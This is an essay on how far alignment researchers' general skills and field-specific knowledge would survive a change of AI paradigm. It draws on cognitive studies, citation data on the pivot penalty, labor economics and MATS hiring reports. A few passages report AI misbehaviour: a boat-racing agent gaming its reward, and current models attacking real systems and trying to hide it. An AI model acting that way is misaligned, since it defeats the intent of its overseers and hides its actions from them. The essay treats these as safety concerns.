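Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a larger break. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of posts from 2025, he argued that language models will not lead to the most powerful AI, and that someone will find a design that learns more like the human brain. His main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry without text from a more advanced species to imitate, using brains that each run on about 20 watts. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and much more efficient way of learning that researchers have yet to discover. An AI of this kind would learn continually from experience, plan with its own model of the world, and pursue whatever goals it had learned from its reward function, the rule that scores what happens to it.

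Byrnes thinks that experience with language models teaches the wrong lesson about an AI that learns by reward. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next and then writes it, so much of its apparent decency comes from the text it learned from. Brains don't turn predictions directly into behavior. Someone who can predict exactly what a rude neighbor will say feels no pull to say it, and people usually copy others only when they want to. An AI that learned by reward could likewise understand human kindness perfectly and have no tendency toward it.

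On this account, the older experience with game-playing agents is the better guide. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Byrnes thinks the design of reward functions is a neglected problem, and he has been studying the brain to learn how people come to care about one another. If he is right, knowledge of attention arithmetic and of how chatbots take on a personality would lose most of its value, while an understanding of over-optimization would become more valuable.

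Nobody has built the AI that Byrnes describes. The brain shows that such a design is possible, but not that it will arrive before language models become dangerous. Reinforcement learning has also become a large part of training current models, which moves them some way toward his picture and makes experience with them somewhat more relevant to his worry than it was when chatbots were mostly imitators. Lindsey's team now investigates behavior such as attacks on real systems and attempts to hide them. This looks more like the boat in the lagoon than like something learned from ordinary text, though a model could have learned deception from text too.

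Byrnes and the 2026 post disagree most sharply about how much time researchers would have. The post assumes that the new AI would be at least as capable as current models but not wildly beyond human ability, and that people could train it to do specific things. Researchers could then rerun their experiments to see which of their old conclusions still hold. Byrnes expects that very little research will be needed to get from a version that seems unimpressive to one far more capable than any person. In that case, researchers could have almost no chance to use their methods, even if the methods transfer well.

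## Evidence on researchers who leave their field

Arguments about what researchers could carry into a new paradigm rest mostly on their impressions of their own skills, but there is some data on how researchers do outside their specialties. Psychologists have given scientists research problems from other specialties, and people who study science have tracked what happens to researchers' papers after the researchers change direction. Someone who moves to another field keeps their general skills but can no longer use much of their specific knowledge, and a change of paradigm would have a similar effect on everyone in a field at once.

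### Scientists on unfamiliar problems

In 1983, Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to increase crop production after several poor years. The participants were political scientists specializing in the Soviet Union, political scientists specializing in other regions, chemists, and students on a course about Soviet domestic policy. Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and students spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

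The chemists did no better than the students, so a scientific career does not seem to make people good at solving problems in general. But running a ministry is different from doing research, and the chemists may have had useful skills but known too little about Soviet farming to apply them.

In Schraagen's 1993 study, which was closer to ordinary research, participants had to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and another brand. Psychologists who worked on other topics were about as systematic as specialists in the senses. They made sure they understood the problem, chose a type of study, then worked out the details, often by running through the study in their heads. Graduate students and undergraduates were less systematic. But other specialists rated the outside psychologists' designs much lower than those of the specialists in the senses.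 The outsiders' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. For instance, a design might have people taste so many drinks in a row that they could no longer tell them apart.

Unlike those two studies, *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) let people see results and try again, as researchers do. The participants were 4 psychologists who studied memory, 6 social and developmental psychologists who did not, and 30 undergraduates from a range of subjects. The two groups of psychologists had similar experience and publication records, but the memory researchers had each published about 20 papers on memory, while the others had published one or two.

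All participants worked on the spacing effect, which is that people remember more when they spread out their studying than when they do it all at once. Even memory researchers did not know the cause, so nobody could recall the answer. Participants read about two possible explanations. The first is that people link what they learn to their surroundings and mood at the time. These change gradually, so spaced study creates links to more varied contexts, and one of them is more likely to match the context of the test. The second is that the mind uses the gaps between encounters with an item to estimate how long it will need that item, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long.

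Participants then spent up to 40 minutes designing experiments on a computer. They set six variables, including the gap between study sessions, the delay before the test, and whether people studied in the same room each time, which allowed almost 400,000 possible experiments. For each experiment they designed, they predicted the results, saw simulated data and decided what to try next. The second explanation was roughly right, but the first was wrong, because changing the room or mood between study sessions had no effect in the simulation.

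To predict which skills would transfer, Schunn and Anderson wrote each skill as a rule and asked whether someone would need to know about memory to follow it. Holding constant a variable that has nothing to do with the theory makes sense in any science, while varying the type of memory test makes sense only to someone who knows that recalling a list and completing half-finished words often give different results. They ended up with ten general measures and three specific ones.

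Both groups of psychologists did equally well on the general measures, and far better than the students. All ten psychologists referred to the two theories while designing their first experiment. Among the students, 64% of those with higher math scores mentioned the theories while designing at least one experiment, compared with 6% of the others. The students broke basic rules for choosing values about a third of the time, for example by comparing two settings that were almost the same, while the psychologists never did. More than a third of the students justified a conclusion about at least one theory purely by their own opinions or experience, even though they had just collected data. General reasoning ability does not seem to explain the gap, because students with higher math scores did only slightly better than the others across all ten measures.

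On the specific measures, the memory researchers did very well and the other psychologists did no better than the students. For example, the memory researchers always chose study gaps and test delays of similar length, because the second theory makes its most distinctive predictions there. Everyone else often did not.

These three skills seem to have affected the final answer. All four memory researchers rejected the wrong theory, and far fewer of the others did. The memory researchers also needed fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.8 for the other psychologists, because they could handle more complicated ones. So an outsider with good general habits can run tidy experiments that test the relevant theories and still not notice that one of them is wrong.

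### How much the laboratory studies can support

Four memory researchers is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of rejecting the wrong theory, all four would still have rejected it one time in sixteen. The equal scores on the general measures don't prove that the two groups were equally good, since a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. Schunn and Anderson recognized this problem, so when they compared groups on individual skills, they marked any difference that chance would produce less than 20% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

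The fields were also close together. Social psychologists and memory researchers go to different conferences and use different theories, but all the experts worked in the same department. Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, therefore tried fields that were further apart. They gave two simulated problems to 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology and 33 undergraduates. The participants had to find out how water conditions such as temperature and acidity affect a bacterium that causes sores on fish, and which characteristics of managers affect how objectively they appraise their employees.

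The graduate students tested a wider range of values than the undergraduates. They changed an average of 1.23 variables per experiment, closer to the ideal of one than the undergraduates' 1.42. They also took much longer notes and used them more often to keep track of hypotheses. On all of these measures, the graduate students did about as well in the other group's field as in their own. This is the best evidence that experimental rigor survives a longer move.

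Harrison and Schunn's study may overstate how well research skills transfer between fields, because people two or three years into a doctorate have less specific knowledge to lose than established researchers. Harrison and Schunn suspected that established experts would have shown more of an advantage in their own field on at least one measure, interpreting a variable whose effect ran opposite to what published research would suggest. They had also planted a range of values that gave extreme results, and the graduate students did not search it more thoroughly in either field, although earlier studies had found that practicing scientists follow up such anomalies. Schunn and Anderson had pointed out that this habit may not transfer well, because people can only investigate surprises if they know what to expect.

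General skills are also harder to teach than people may assume. In *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, Schunn and Anderson gave the spacing problem to 22 psychology students who had not yet taken a research methods course and 41 who had just finished one. The second group did only modestly better, even on the most basic skills, many of which the courses did not explicitly cover. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, a conference paper about the study of psychologists, reports that people can pick up some field-specific skills with minimal experience of the field. If that is also true in alignment, a training program for newcomers might do better to spend its time on supervised practice in designing experiments and let people learn some of the details of current systems as they go.

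The studies provide little evidence about research taste. Schunn and Anderson note that their task did not involve developing research questions or proposing theories. They gave participants the question, both theories and a list of variables, whereas the researchers who tested sparse autoencoders had to work out what a good control would be in a transformer. Wentworth's claim that physicists see ways into hard alignment problems and Nanda's warning that taste often translates poorly from other fields are both about finding the question and the approach, so none of these experiments can settle which of them is right.

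### What moving costs

Published papers test research taste better than a 40-minute task does, because researchers had to choose the problem as well as solve it. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each paper departed from its author's recent work and how often other researchers cited it.

They call this distance the pivot size, and calculate it from the journals that the author cites. Suppose that over the past three years a researcher cited a computer vision journal 30 times and a machine learning journal 40 times. Their new paper cites the machine learning journal 30 times and a neuroscience journal 40 times. As lists of citations to the three journals, these are u = (30, 40, 0) and v = (0, 30, 40). The pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

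pivot = 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|)

The numerator is 30 × 0 + 40 × 30 + 0 × 40 = 1,200. Each list has length 50, since 30² + 40² = 50², so the denominator is 50 × 50 = 2,500. The similarity is 1,200 / 2,500 = 0.48, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before has a pivot size of 0, and one that cites none of them has a pivot size of 1.

Hill and colleagues give three examples from research on COVID-19 in 2020. The pivot size was 0.18 for a researcher who had studied bat viruses and a related coronavirus in camels and then wrote about isolating the new virus. It was 0.51 for one who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and then wrote about a COVID vaccine, and 0.95 for one who had mostly modeled urban crime and then wrote about forecasting the spread of COVID. The last score may overstate the change in expertise. One of that researcher's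 earlier papers was about viral processes on networks, so some of the mathematics probably carried over even though the journals did not.

Across 25.8 million papers, 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers with the largest pivots. Larger pivots were linked to fewer highly cited papers in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough data, and in most of those fields the link has grown stronger over time. Switching to a new broad field typically raises pivot size from about 0.5 to 0.7, which corresponds to a 40% lower chance of writing a highly cited paper.

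Large pivots are also harder to publish. Journals eventually published nearly all of the 2015 to 2018 preprints (papers posted before journal review) with the smallest pivots, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the 2.2% chance of being highly cited applied to published papers, an attempt at a very large pivot would produce a highly cited paper only about 1.5% of the time.

### Whether newcomers lose skill or only reputation

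These figures compare different people, and researchers who move a lot may be less successful and would have written fewer highly cited papers anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared papers by the same person, and papers by the same person in the same journal. They fitted a straight line to the relationship in papers from 2005 to 2010 and got the following estimates.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Fall in the chance of a highly cited paper between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1 |
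|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 percentage points |
| The author | 4.1 points |
| The author and the field of the journal | 4.3 points |
| The author and the journal | 3.1 points |

Comparing papers by the same person removes nearly half of the original difference. The remaining difference is still large relative to an average paper's 5% chance of being highly cited.

The last row helps test whether newcomers face prejudice. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who has published outside their own field, treats the penalty as evidence of bias against researchers who explore. Readers may not know or trust a newcomer, whatever the quality of the work. A penalty caused by such bias would be weak evidence about what alignment researchers can do in a new field. But two papers by one author in the same journal reach much the same readers, who presumably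 think about as well of the author in both cases. The penalty is 26% smaller in that comparison than when only the author is held fixed, so reputation and choice of journal may explain about a quarter of it.

The penalty also applies to early-career researchers, who have little reputation to lose. The estimated fall was 5.0 points for authors within three years of their first paper, compared with 3.1 for authors at least ten years into their careers. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the penalty comes mainly from losing an established name. High-pivot patents also have lower market value, as measured by the change in the owner's share price on the day of the patent, and investors have less reason than academics to care whether an inventor is an outsider.

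*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, suggests that both explanations are partly true. Applicants who want to change discipline already do worse in admissions. About three-quarters of this penalty goes away if one of their recommendation letters comes from someone who publishes in the new discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. A single letter can't teach an applicant a discipline, so much of the penalty must come from admissions committees' doubts or the applicant's lack of connections. The doubts had some basis, since students who switched were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce the exceptional work that might have justified the risk.

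### Moves that researchers did not plan

Researchers often choose when to leave a field, and may do so because their old work is going badly. To get around this, Hill and colleagues took 13,455 retracted papers and followed other scientists who had cited them before the retraction. A retraction makes the work that builds on a paper look less reliable, which gives these scientists an outside reason to change direction. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and had published at a similar rate.

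After a retraction, scientists who had cited the retracted paper more than once increased their pivot size by 0.037 more than the comparison group did, and their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points more. If the whole fall came from moving, a complete change of direction would lower that chance by about 19 percentage points (0.7/0.037), several times the estimate from comparing papers by the same author.

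It is hard to believe that moving alone lowers the chance this much. The calculation assumes that a retraction hurts people only by making them move, but it also makes some of what they know worthless, even if they stay. A smaller study also suggests this. In a 2015 project, psychologists repeated 100 experiments published in 2008, and 64 failed to replicate. Researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the failed results then moved by only 0.014 more than others, but their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 1.5 points more. Dividing 1.5 by 0.014 would imply a reduction of over 100 points from moving, which is impossible. The estimate is very noisy, but part of the loss probably came from the damage to their knowledge.

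A retraction devalues people's knowledge and makes them move at the same time. This is a flaw in the data for studying moves, but it makes the data more relevant to a change of paradigm, which would have both effects too. The best number to take from the data is the simple one, a fall of 0.7 points after the retraction of a paper that someone had used more than once, though a new kind of AI would invalidate much more than one paper.

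The COVID pandemic was the opposite case, where a new problem attracted researchers from many fields. Hill and colleagues judged COVID papers by the journals that accepted them, since citations take time to build up, and found that larger pivots were still associated with lower impact. The papers had on average 1.5 more authors than usual for their field, and those authors worked with new collaborators unusually often. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but the penalty for pivoting persisted in all types of team.

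The pivot penalty was less consistent for COVID papers. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from the same year. Part of the difference may be noise, because many fields had few COVID papers. Outsiders may also be at less of a disadvantage on a subject that is new to everyone. Even so, a researcher who had already studied a related coronavirus had a head start over one who had modeled crime.

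### A stable personal factor

Comparing papers by the same author removes differences between people, which are large. In the data behind the table, pivot size alone explains about 0.5% of the variation in which papers become highly cited. Adding a separate term for each author raises this to 21.5%, though part of the increase arises because a model with that many terms will fit some noise. Moving lowers the odds of a highly cited paper on average, but who the author is explains much more of the variation than how far they have moved.

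Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tried to put a number on this difference. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. In their model, the number of citations c that a paper gets in its first ten years is

c = Q × p,

where p is the potential of the project, which varies by luck in the same way for everyone, and Q is a fixed number for each scientist. Q can be estimated from a scientist's record by taking the average logarithm of their papers' citations, subtracting 0.92 (the average for log p), and undoing the logarithm. In practice, this means dividing a scientist's typical number of citations by about 2.5. A physicist whose typical paper gets 10 citations has a Q of about 4. If they happen to take on a project with a potential of 25, they will get 100 citations, whereas a colleague with a Q of 1 would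 get 25.

Q appears to be stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of the physicists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. They also found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers.

This result is some evidence against the view that taste keeps improving with experience, since later papers should then be better. It is consistent with Sourbut's account, because a stock of taste that wears out as fast as it grows would level off. Experience might still improve judgment in ways that citations don't capture.

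The data don't show that Q is a general skill that would survive any change of field. Sinatra and colleagues say that they don't know where Q comes from. A scientist's education, institution, gender or subfield could all affect it, and all of these can stay the same for decades. A physicist who spends a career at a famous university in a popular subfield could have a high and stable Q mostly because of the university and the subfield.

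The sample also leaves out the people who would be most informative. To be included, a physicist had to publish in the *Physical Review* journals at least once every five years, so the data omit anyone who stopped publishing there after leaving physics for biology, or who left research early. Q also appears stable within each of six other disciplines, including biology and economics, but this doesn't show that a person would keep the same Q after moving from one to another.

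### How far the comparison with a paradigm change goes

A researcher who changes field competes with people who already know it, but in a change of paradigm, many of those people lose much of their knowledge too. The pivot penalty is a poor guide to such a change because it measures success by rank, as the chance that a paper is among the 5% most cited. If a new kind of AI halved what every alignment researcher could achieve, 5% of their papers would still be in the top 5%, and the measured penalty would be zero. Safety depends on the quality of the work, which could fall a great deal without any change in the ranking.

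The measure is also less reliable in AI than in most fields. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal. An AI researcher who works on one topic for years and always cites the latest conference papers would seem to change direction every year. Ten fields did not show the usual penalty, and the three largest were areas of computing. Hill and colleagues think the database's treatment of proceedings may be the reason. The larger areas of computer science did show the penalty, but its size there is hard to interpret.

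Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report related doubts from an outside evaluator of the pivot study, who questioned using journals instead of fields and asked whether the rewards for moving might come later. Hill and colleagues have reasonable answers to both. The penalty remains when they use 154 research fields in place of journals, and it looks similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years.

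The evaluator is also concerned that the study says too little about the benefits of pivoting, which is harder to answer. Papers with large pivots tend to draw on combinations of journals that are rare in science, so outsiders seem to bring in unusual ideas. Such ideas might be especially valuable in a field that may be working on the wrong problems, even if few people cite them at first. Citations are also a doubtful measure of whether research makes AI safer, since a paper can be cited often because it is easy to build on. Patents offer a partial check because they reflect practical use, and inventors also cite high-pivot papers less often. But patents don't show whether a method would prevent a catastrophe any better than citations do.

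Finally, the penalty measures only the period just after a move. Pivot size compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so someone who stays in a new field for three years no longer counts as a newcomer. The study of doctoral students suggests that the disadvantage can last longer than that for people at the start of their careers. It's not clear how much of the gap remains after five years for established researchers, which would matter most if a new paradigm lasted for a decade.

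*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies a large past change in AI, the sudden rise of deep learning, which it treats as a shock. It identifies typical deep learning papers by the vocabulary in their abstracts, then uses numerical representations of papers' content to measure how close each scientist's work from 2003 to 2012 was to the typical deep learning paper. Among scientists near the middle of this range, those whose earlier work was closer to deep learning were significantly more productive after 2013. The study's explanation is that they were already working on the winning topics and had less need to adapt.

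When a paradigm changes, the people who were working on the new approach before it became dominant can be the established researchers. A researcher who arrives later is in much the same position as someone who changes field.

The study compares scientists by what they worked on and doesn't measure their general skills, so it can't show whether stronger mathematics or better experimental habits helped researchers who started far from deep learning catch up faster. It does show that specific knowledge can become more valuable when the paradigm changes, if it is knowledge of the right approach. In 2010, most AI researchers did not expect deep learning to be that approach.

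## Weighing the two kinds of expertise

The researchers who were already working on deep learning in 2010 did well afterward partly because of what they knew, but they also needed general skills to use that knowledge. Saying that one kind of expertise "dominates" can mean at least three things: that it produces more of a researcher's output, that it explains more of the difference between researchers, or that it keeps more of its value after a change of paradigm. General skill could easily dominate in one of these senses and hardly matter in another.

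### Output, and differences between people

General skill and specific knowledge probably depend on each other, which makes it hard to define the share of a researcher's output that comes from each. Someone with excellent experimental habits who can't get a model to run produces nothing, and neither does someone who can run any model but can't tell a real effect from noise. If output is the product of the two, taking away either one removes all of it, so each could be credited with 100%. Asking which contributes more then makes as little sense as asking whether a room's length or its width contributes more to its area. Shares would be easy to define if the two simply added up. For example, if general skill gave a researcher 8 useful results a year and specific knowledge gave 2 more, general skill would produce 80% of the output.

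Growth in output can still be divided between general skill and specific knowledge. Suppose output is the product of the two, and over a decade a researcher's general skill triples while their specific knowledge doubles, so output grows sixfold. Since ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6, general skill accounts for 1.10/1.79, or 61%, of the growth measured in logarithms. Economists often split wage growth this way. The result depends on the chosen starting point, though, and leaves out what the researcher could already do at that point.

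A skill that everyone has equally can't explain differences between people. If three researchers each get 8 results from general skill, and get 1, 2 and 3 from specific knowledge, their outputs are 9, 10 and 11. General skill produces 80% of the total, but all the variation comes from specific knowledge. If a fourth person joins who gets 2 results from each, general skill explains more than 90% of the variation, although nothing about the first three has changed.

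Some of the disagreement about alignment researchers may arise because people are comparing different groups. Wentworth compares physicists with typical newcomers, so he sees large differences in technical background. A mentor who compares people from one highly selective program may see almost none.

### A model of one paradigm change

How much a researcher would lose if the paradigm changed depends on both of these measures, and also on how quickly the researcher can relearn and how long they will keep working afterward. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how these factors compare.

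Let general skill and specific knowledge both equal 1 before the change. General skill stays at 1. Specific knowledge drops to 0.25, because some of it carries over, and then recovers according to

S(t) = 1 − 0.75e^(−t),

where t is the number of years since the change. It reaches 0.72 after one year, 0.90 after two and 0.96 after three.

If output is the average of the two, it first falls to 0.625. The shortfall after t years is 0.375e^(−t), which adds up to 0.375 of a year's work, or four and a half months. If output is the square root of their product, it first falls further, to 0.5, and the shortfall adds up to 1 − 2 ln(4/3), or about 0.42 of a year's work, roughly five months. So over a long enough period, it makes little difference in which of these ways the two kinds of expertise combine.

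Over ten years, either loss is about 4% of the researcher's output. But only one year may remain after the change, because the researcher is about to retire or a dangerous system is about to arrive. In that case, the researcher loses 24% of that year's output under the average and 28% under the square root.

In the formula S(t) = 1 − 0.75e^(−t/τ), τ sets the speed of relearning and is the time it takes to close 63% of the gap. In the table, the lower figure in each range is calculated with output as the average, and the higher one with output as the square root of the product.

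| Relearning time τ | 1 year remains | 3 years remain | 10 years remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16–19% | 6–7% | 2% |
| 1 year | 24–28% | 12–14% | 4% |
| 3 years | 32–40% | 24–28% | 11–12% |

Only the ratio of relearning time to time left matters, so a researcher who needs three years to relearn and has three years left loses the same share as one who needs one year and has one left.

The ratio of relearning time to time left can easily matter more than the balance between the two kinds of expertise. If a researcher's output is a weighted average of the two, with three-quarters of the weight on specific knowledge, a one-year relearning time and ten years left, they lose 5.6% of their output. Another researcher with the same relearning time and only a quarter of the weight on specific knowledge, but one year left, loses 12%.

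The model probably understates the value of general skill because it may also speed up relearning. If good experimental habits cut the relearning time from a year to six months, someone with one year left would lose 16–19% instead of 24–28%. Sourbut made a similar point about people who learn more from each experiment.

On the other hand, knowledge of the new systems could be the most useful thing to learn just after the change. If output is the square root of general skill times specific knowledge, raising specific knowledge from 0.25 to 0.35 lifts output from 0.50 to 0.59, while raising general skill from 1 to 1.1 lifts it only to 0.52. If output is the average of the two, either improvement adds 0.05. So even someone who cares most about lasting skills may have reason to spend the first months after a change on details that will go out of date.

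Two of the assumptions are optimistic. The curve rises fastest at the start, when there would be few mentors or papers to learn from, so real recovery might begin slowly. The model also counts every month of work equally. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could become extremely capable soon after it appears, the early months would matter most, when researchers would know least.

### What wages show about skills that carry over

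Most empirical estimates of how much skill carries over when people change jobs come from labor economics. Gathmann and Schönberg's *How General is Human Capital?* (2008) follows the careers of West German men using a 2% sample of social security records from 1975 to 2001. It combines these records with surveys in which 30,000 employees at a time reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, selling, teaching or planning.

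One study recorded the share of workers in each of 64 occupations who did each task. It calculated the distance between two occupations from these shares, with the formula that Hill and colleagues later used for pivot size. Printers and paper processors were the closest pair, at 0.002, and bankers and unskilled construction workers were the furthest apart.

Gathmann and Schönberg use the distances between occupations to separate three kinds of experience. General experience counts in any job, and occupation-specific experience counts only in the occupation where it was gained. Task-specific experience carries over in proportion to how similar the new tasks are. Someone who works for a year and then moves to an occupation at a distance of 0.5 would arrive with about half a year of task-specific experience.

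Workers usually choose when to change jobs, which makes their wages hard to interpret. One set of estimates is therefore based only on men who lost their jobs because their workplace closed. Among university graduates, the three kinds of experience together raised wages by 36% over the first ten years of work. General experience accounted for 46% of this growth, task-specific experience for 40% and occupation-specific experience for 14%. In the published article, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) put the task-specific share at up to 52% of overall wage growth.

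A graduate who loses such a job after ten years in an occupation would earn 12.3% less in a similar occupation and 30.1% less in a distant one. Each year had added about 1% to his wage that counted only in the old occupation and 2.3% that could carry over to similar ones. Any move therefore loses him about 10 points. He keeps about nine-tenths of the other 23 points if he moves to a similar occupation, but little more than a tenth if he moves to a distant one. These figures leave out the loss of a job that suited him well, so the real loss is probably higher.

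Much of what people learn at work is neither fully general nor tied to one job, and its value after a move depends on where they go. The size of this middle category may be the most useful result for alignment research. It gives some support for sorting expertise into several levels instead of two.

The study's percentages apply less well to a change of paradigm. An interpretability researcher who switched from transformers to some other design would still plan studies, write programs and analyze results, so the study's list of 19 tasks would show almost no change. The study would then predict a loss of little more than the occupation-specific part, but it can't detect a change in the knowledge needed for one task. The workers in the study, like the researchers in the pivot data, moved to places where other people already knew the job, which would not be true after a change of paradigm. The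 percentages describe growth after graduation, so they leave out the general skills that people brought from university.

A single number for the distance between two jobs also leaves out the direction of the move. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) point out that the usual measures treat a salesperson who becomes a professional negotiator the same as a negotiator who becomes a salesperson, although one may need to learn new skills and the other may only stop using old ones. In AI, a learning theorist who started training models might need different help from an engineer who started proving theorems, though the distance is the same.

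### How fast technical skills go out of date

Skills can lose value when a job changes, as well as when a worker changes occupation. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared almost 23 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either did not exist in 2007 or was at least 20 times rarer then. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or become at least five times rarer by 2019.

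One study compared job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 by the same employer, in the same city, for the same occupation, to avoid mistaking a change in who advertises for a change in the work. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47% of the 2019 advertisements asked for at least one new skill, such as the programming language Python. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements asked for a skill that had become obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for animation on websites. In computing and engineering, about 41% of advertisements asked for new skills, whether they were for beginners or for people with at least 12 years of experience.

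Deming and Noray describe earnings in a career as a race between learning and obsolescence:

earnings in year t = w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1).

Here w is the pay rate in that career, H is what a person learned in school, a is how much they learn each year, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. Suppose w and H are both 1 and a is 0.1. After ten years the learning term has doubled to 2. If 2% of tasks change each year, earnings are 2 × 0.98^10, or 1.63. If 5% change, they are 1.20. A person who learns twice as fast would earn 2.45 in the slower-changing career and 1.80 in the faster-changing one. Their lead over the ordinary learner is therefore 0.82 in the first career and 0.60 in the second.

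Fast learners therefore have a reason to leave fields that change quickly, and data on American workers fit this. At age 24, people who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science and technology, but by age 40 this difference had disappeared. Alignment research could lose some of its most adaptable people in the same way.

Earnings also followed the expected pattern. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than most other graduates early in their careers and 33% more by age 50, so the advantage shrank but most of it remained. These figures compare people of different ages over the same few years rather than following individuals, so older graduates may also have studied different material from younger ones.

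The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees. Among people with other degrees who worked in computing or engineering, the advantage fell from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade. For computer scientists and engineers who worked in other fields, the advantage grew with age. This may be because a technical education also provides general skills that last, or because these graduates were more able to begin with.

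The skills required of scientists changed more slowly than those required of programmers. Computer occupations score 4.8 on Deming and Noray's index of change in required skills, compared with 3.5 for life scientists, 3.4 for physical scientists, 1.6 for primary and secondary school teachers, and an average of about 3.0. Alignment research mixes science with programming, so it would probably score between 3.4 and 4.8, though the data end in 2019 and the pace of change in AI has risen since.

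Specific software accounts for about a third of the turnover in advertised skills, so much of what the index measures is the replacement of tools. Relearning a tool can be quick. Deming and Noray cite a study which found that demand for Flash programmers collapsed after Apple announced it would no longer support Flash, but their wages did not suffer because they soon picked up other skills. In terms of the model, their relearning time was short compared with their remaining careers. A new paradigm would replace many tools at once, along with the concepts behind them.

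### What mentors and employers look for

No study has measured these quantities for alignment researchers, but there are several rounds of interviews with the people who mentor and hire them. *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* (2023) reports what seven mentors at MATS said made their best scholars stand out. They named perseverance, resourcefulness when stuck (including a willingness to ask for help), concrete models of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and language models, and the ability to explain research briefly. Only expertise in machine learning is clearly tied to the current paradigm, and mentors who studied language models valued it most.

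A commenter who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years agreed with the list, and would nearly always hire someone at the 90th percentile on two or three of these qualities over someone at the 70th percentile with a world-class result in a mathematics olympiad. This is weaker evidence against Wentworth than it first appears, because the commenter was considering only people who could earn above-average grades in a science degree at a good university and were already interested in alignment. Technical ability varies less within that group, so it explains less. Another commenter suspected that several of the listed qualities are strongly correlated with intelligence, and that mentors were using them as a polite way to describe it.

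*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes what employers want, based on 31 interviews that MATS conducted in early 2024. It sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and develop new research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next ones. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it, but are best at managing people and projects.

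At the time, organizations with fewer than ten staff and safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators. Organizations with ten to thirty staff most wanted amplifiers. Hardly anyone was looking for connectors, partly because a small organization usually forms around the ideas of its founder, who is a connector, and needs other people to carry them out. Academics valued connectors more highly than the companies did. The report attributes this to transformers being the main subject at the companies but only one of several active paradigms in academic AI.

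Connectors' skills are valuable even if organizations want few connectors. One commenter compared asking existing organizations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. One of the report's writers said in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. If so, a single connector can set the direction for dozens of people.

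The types also differ in how easily organizations can hire them from outside the field. They often hired amplifiers with little AI safety experience. Iterators from other fields could need six months or more of further training. Hiring connectors from outside was nearly impossible, because people mostly learn to reason about AI safety by doing it for a long time. Connectors' knowledge is therefore specific to the field, but not necessarily to the paradigm. Much of it concerns threat models and how advanced AI might behave, and those ideas could outlast the transformer. However, many connectors have built elaborate models of the risk that nobody can yet test, so their knowledge could turn out to be wrong.

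The six-month figure for iterators is the closest thing to a measured relearning time. It would put a researcher in the top row of the table, where a change of paradigm causes a 2% loss over ten years. Relearning after a change of paradigm would probably take longer, because the iterators were training to become employable, not to match a leading specialist, and they could learn from people who already knew the systems.

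MATS Research repeated the exercise with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to develop. Organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they wanted people who could contribute right away with little guidance. They relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted who had worked with the candidate, and some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

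Employers may therefore say that they value taste, which takes years to develop, while hiring for immediate output. The evidence is also imprecise, since MATS calls the newer report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The writer's impression was that the three types remain useful but companies increasingly want iterators with exceptional taste, or people who are both iterators and connectors.

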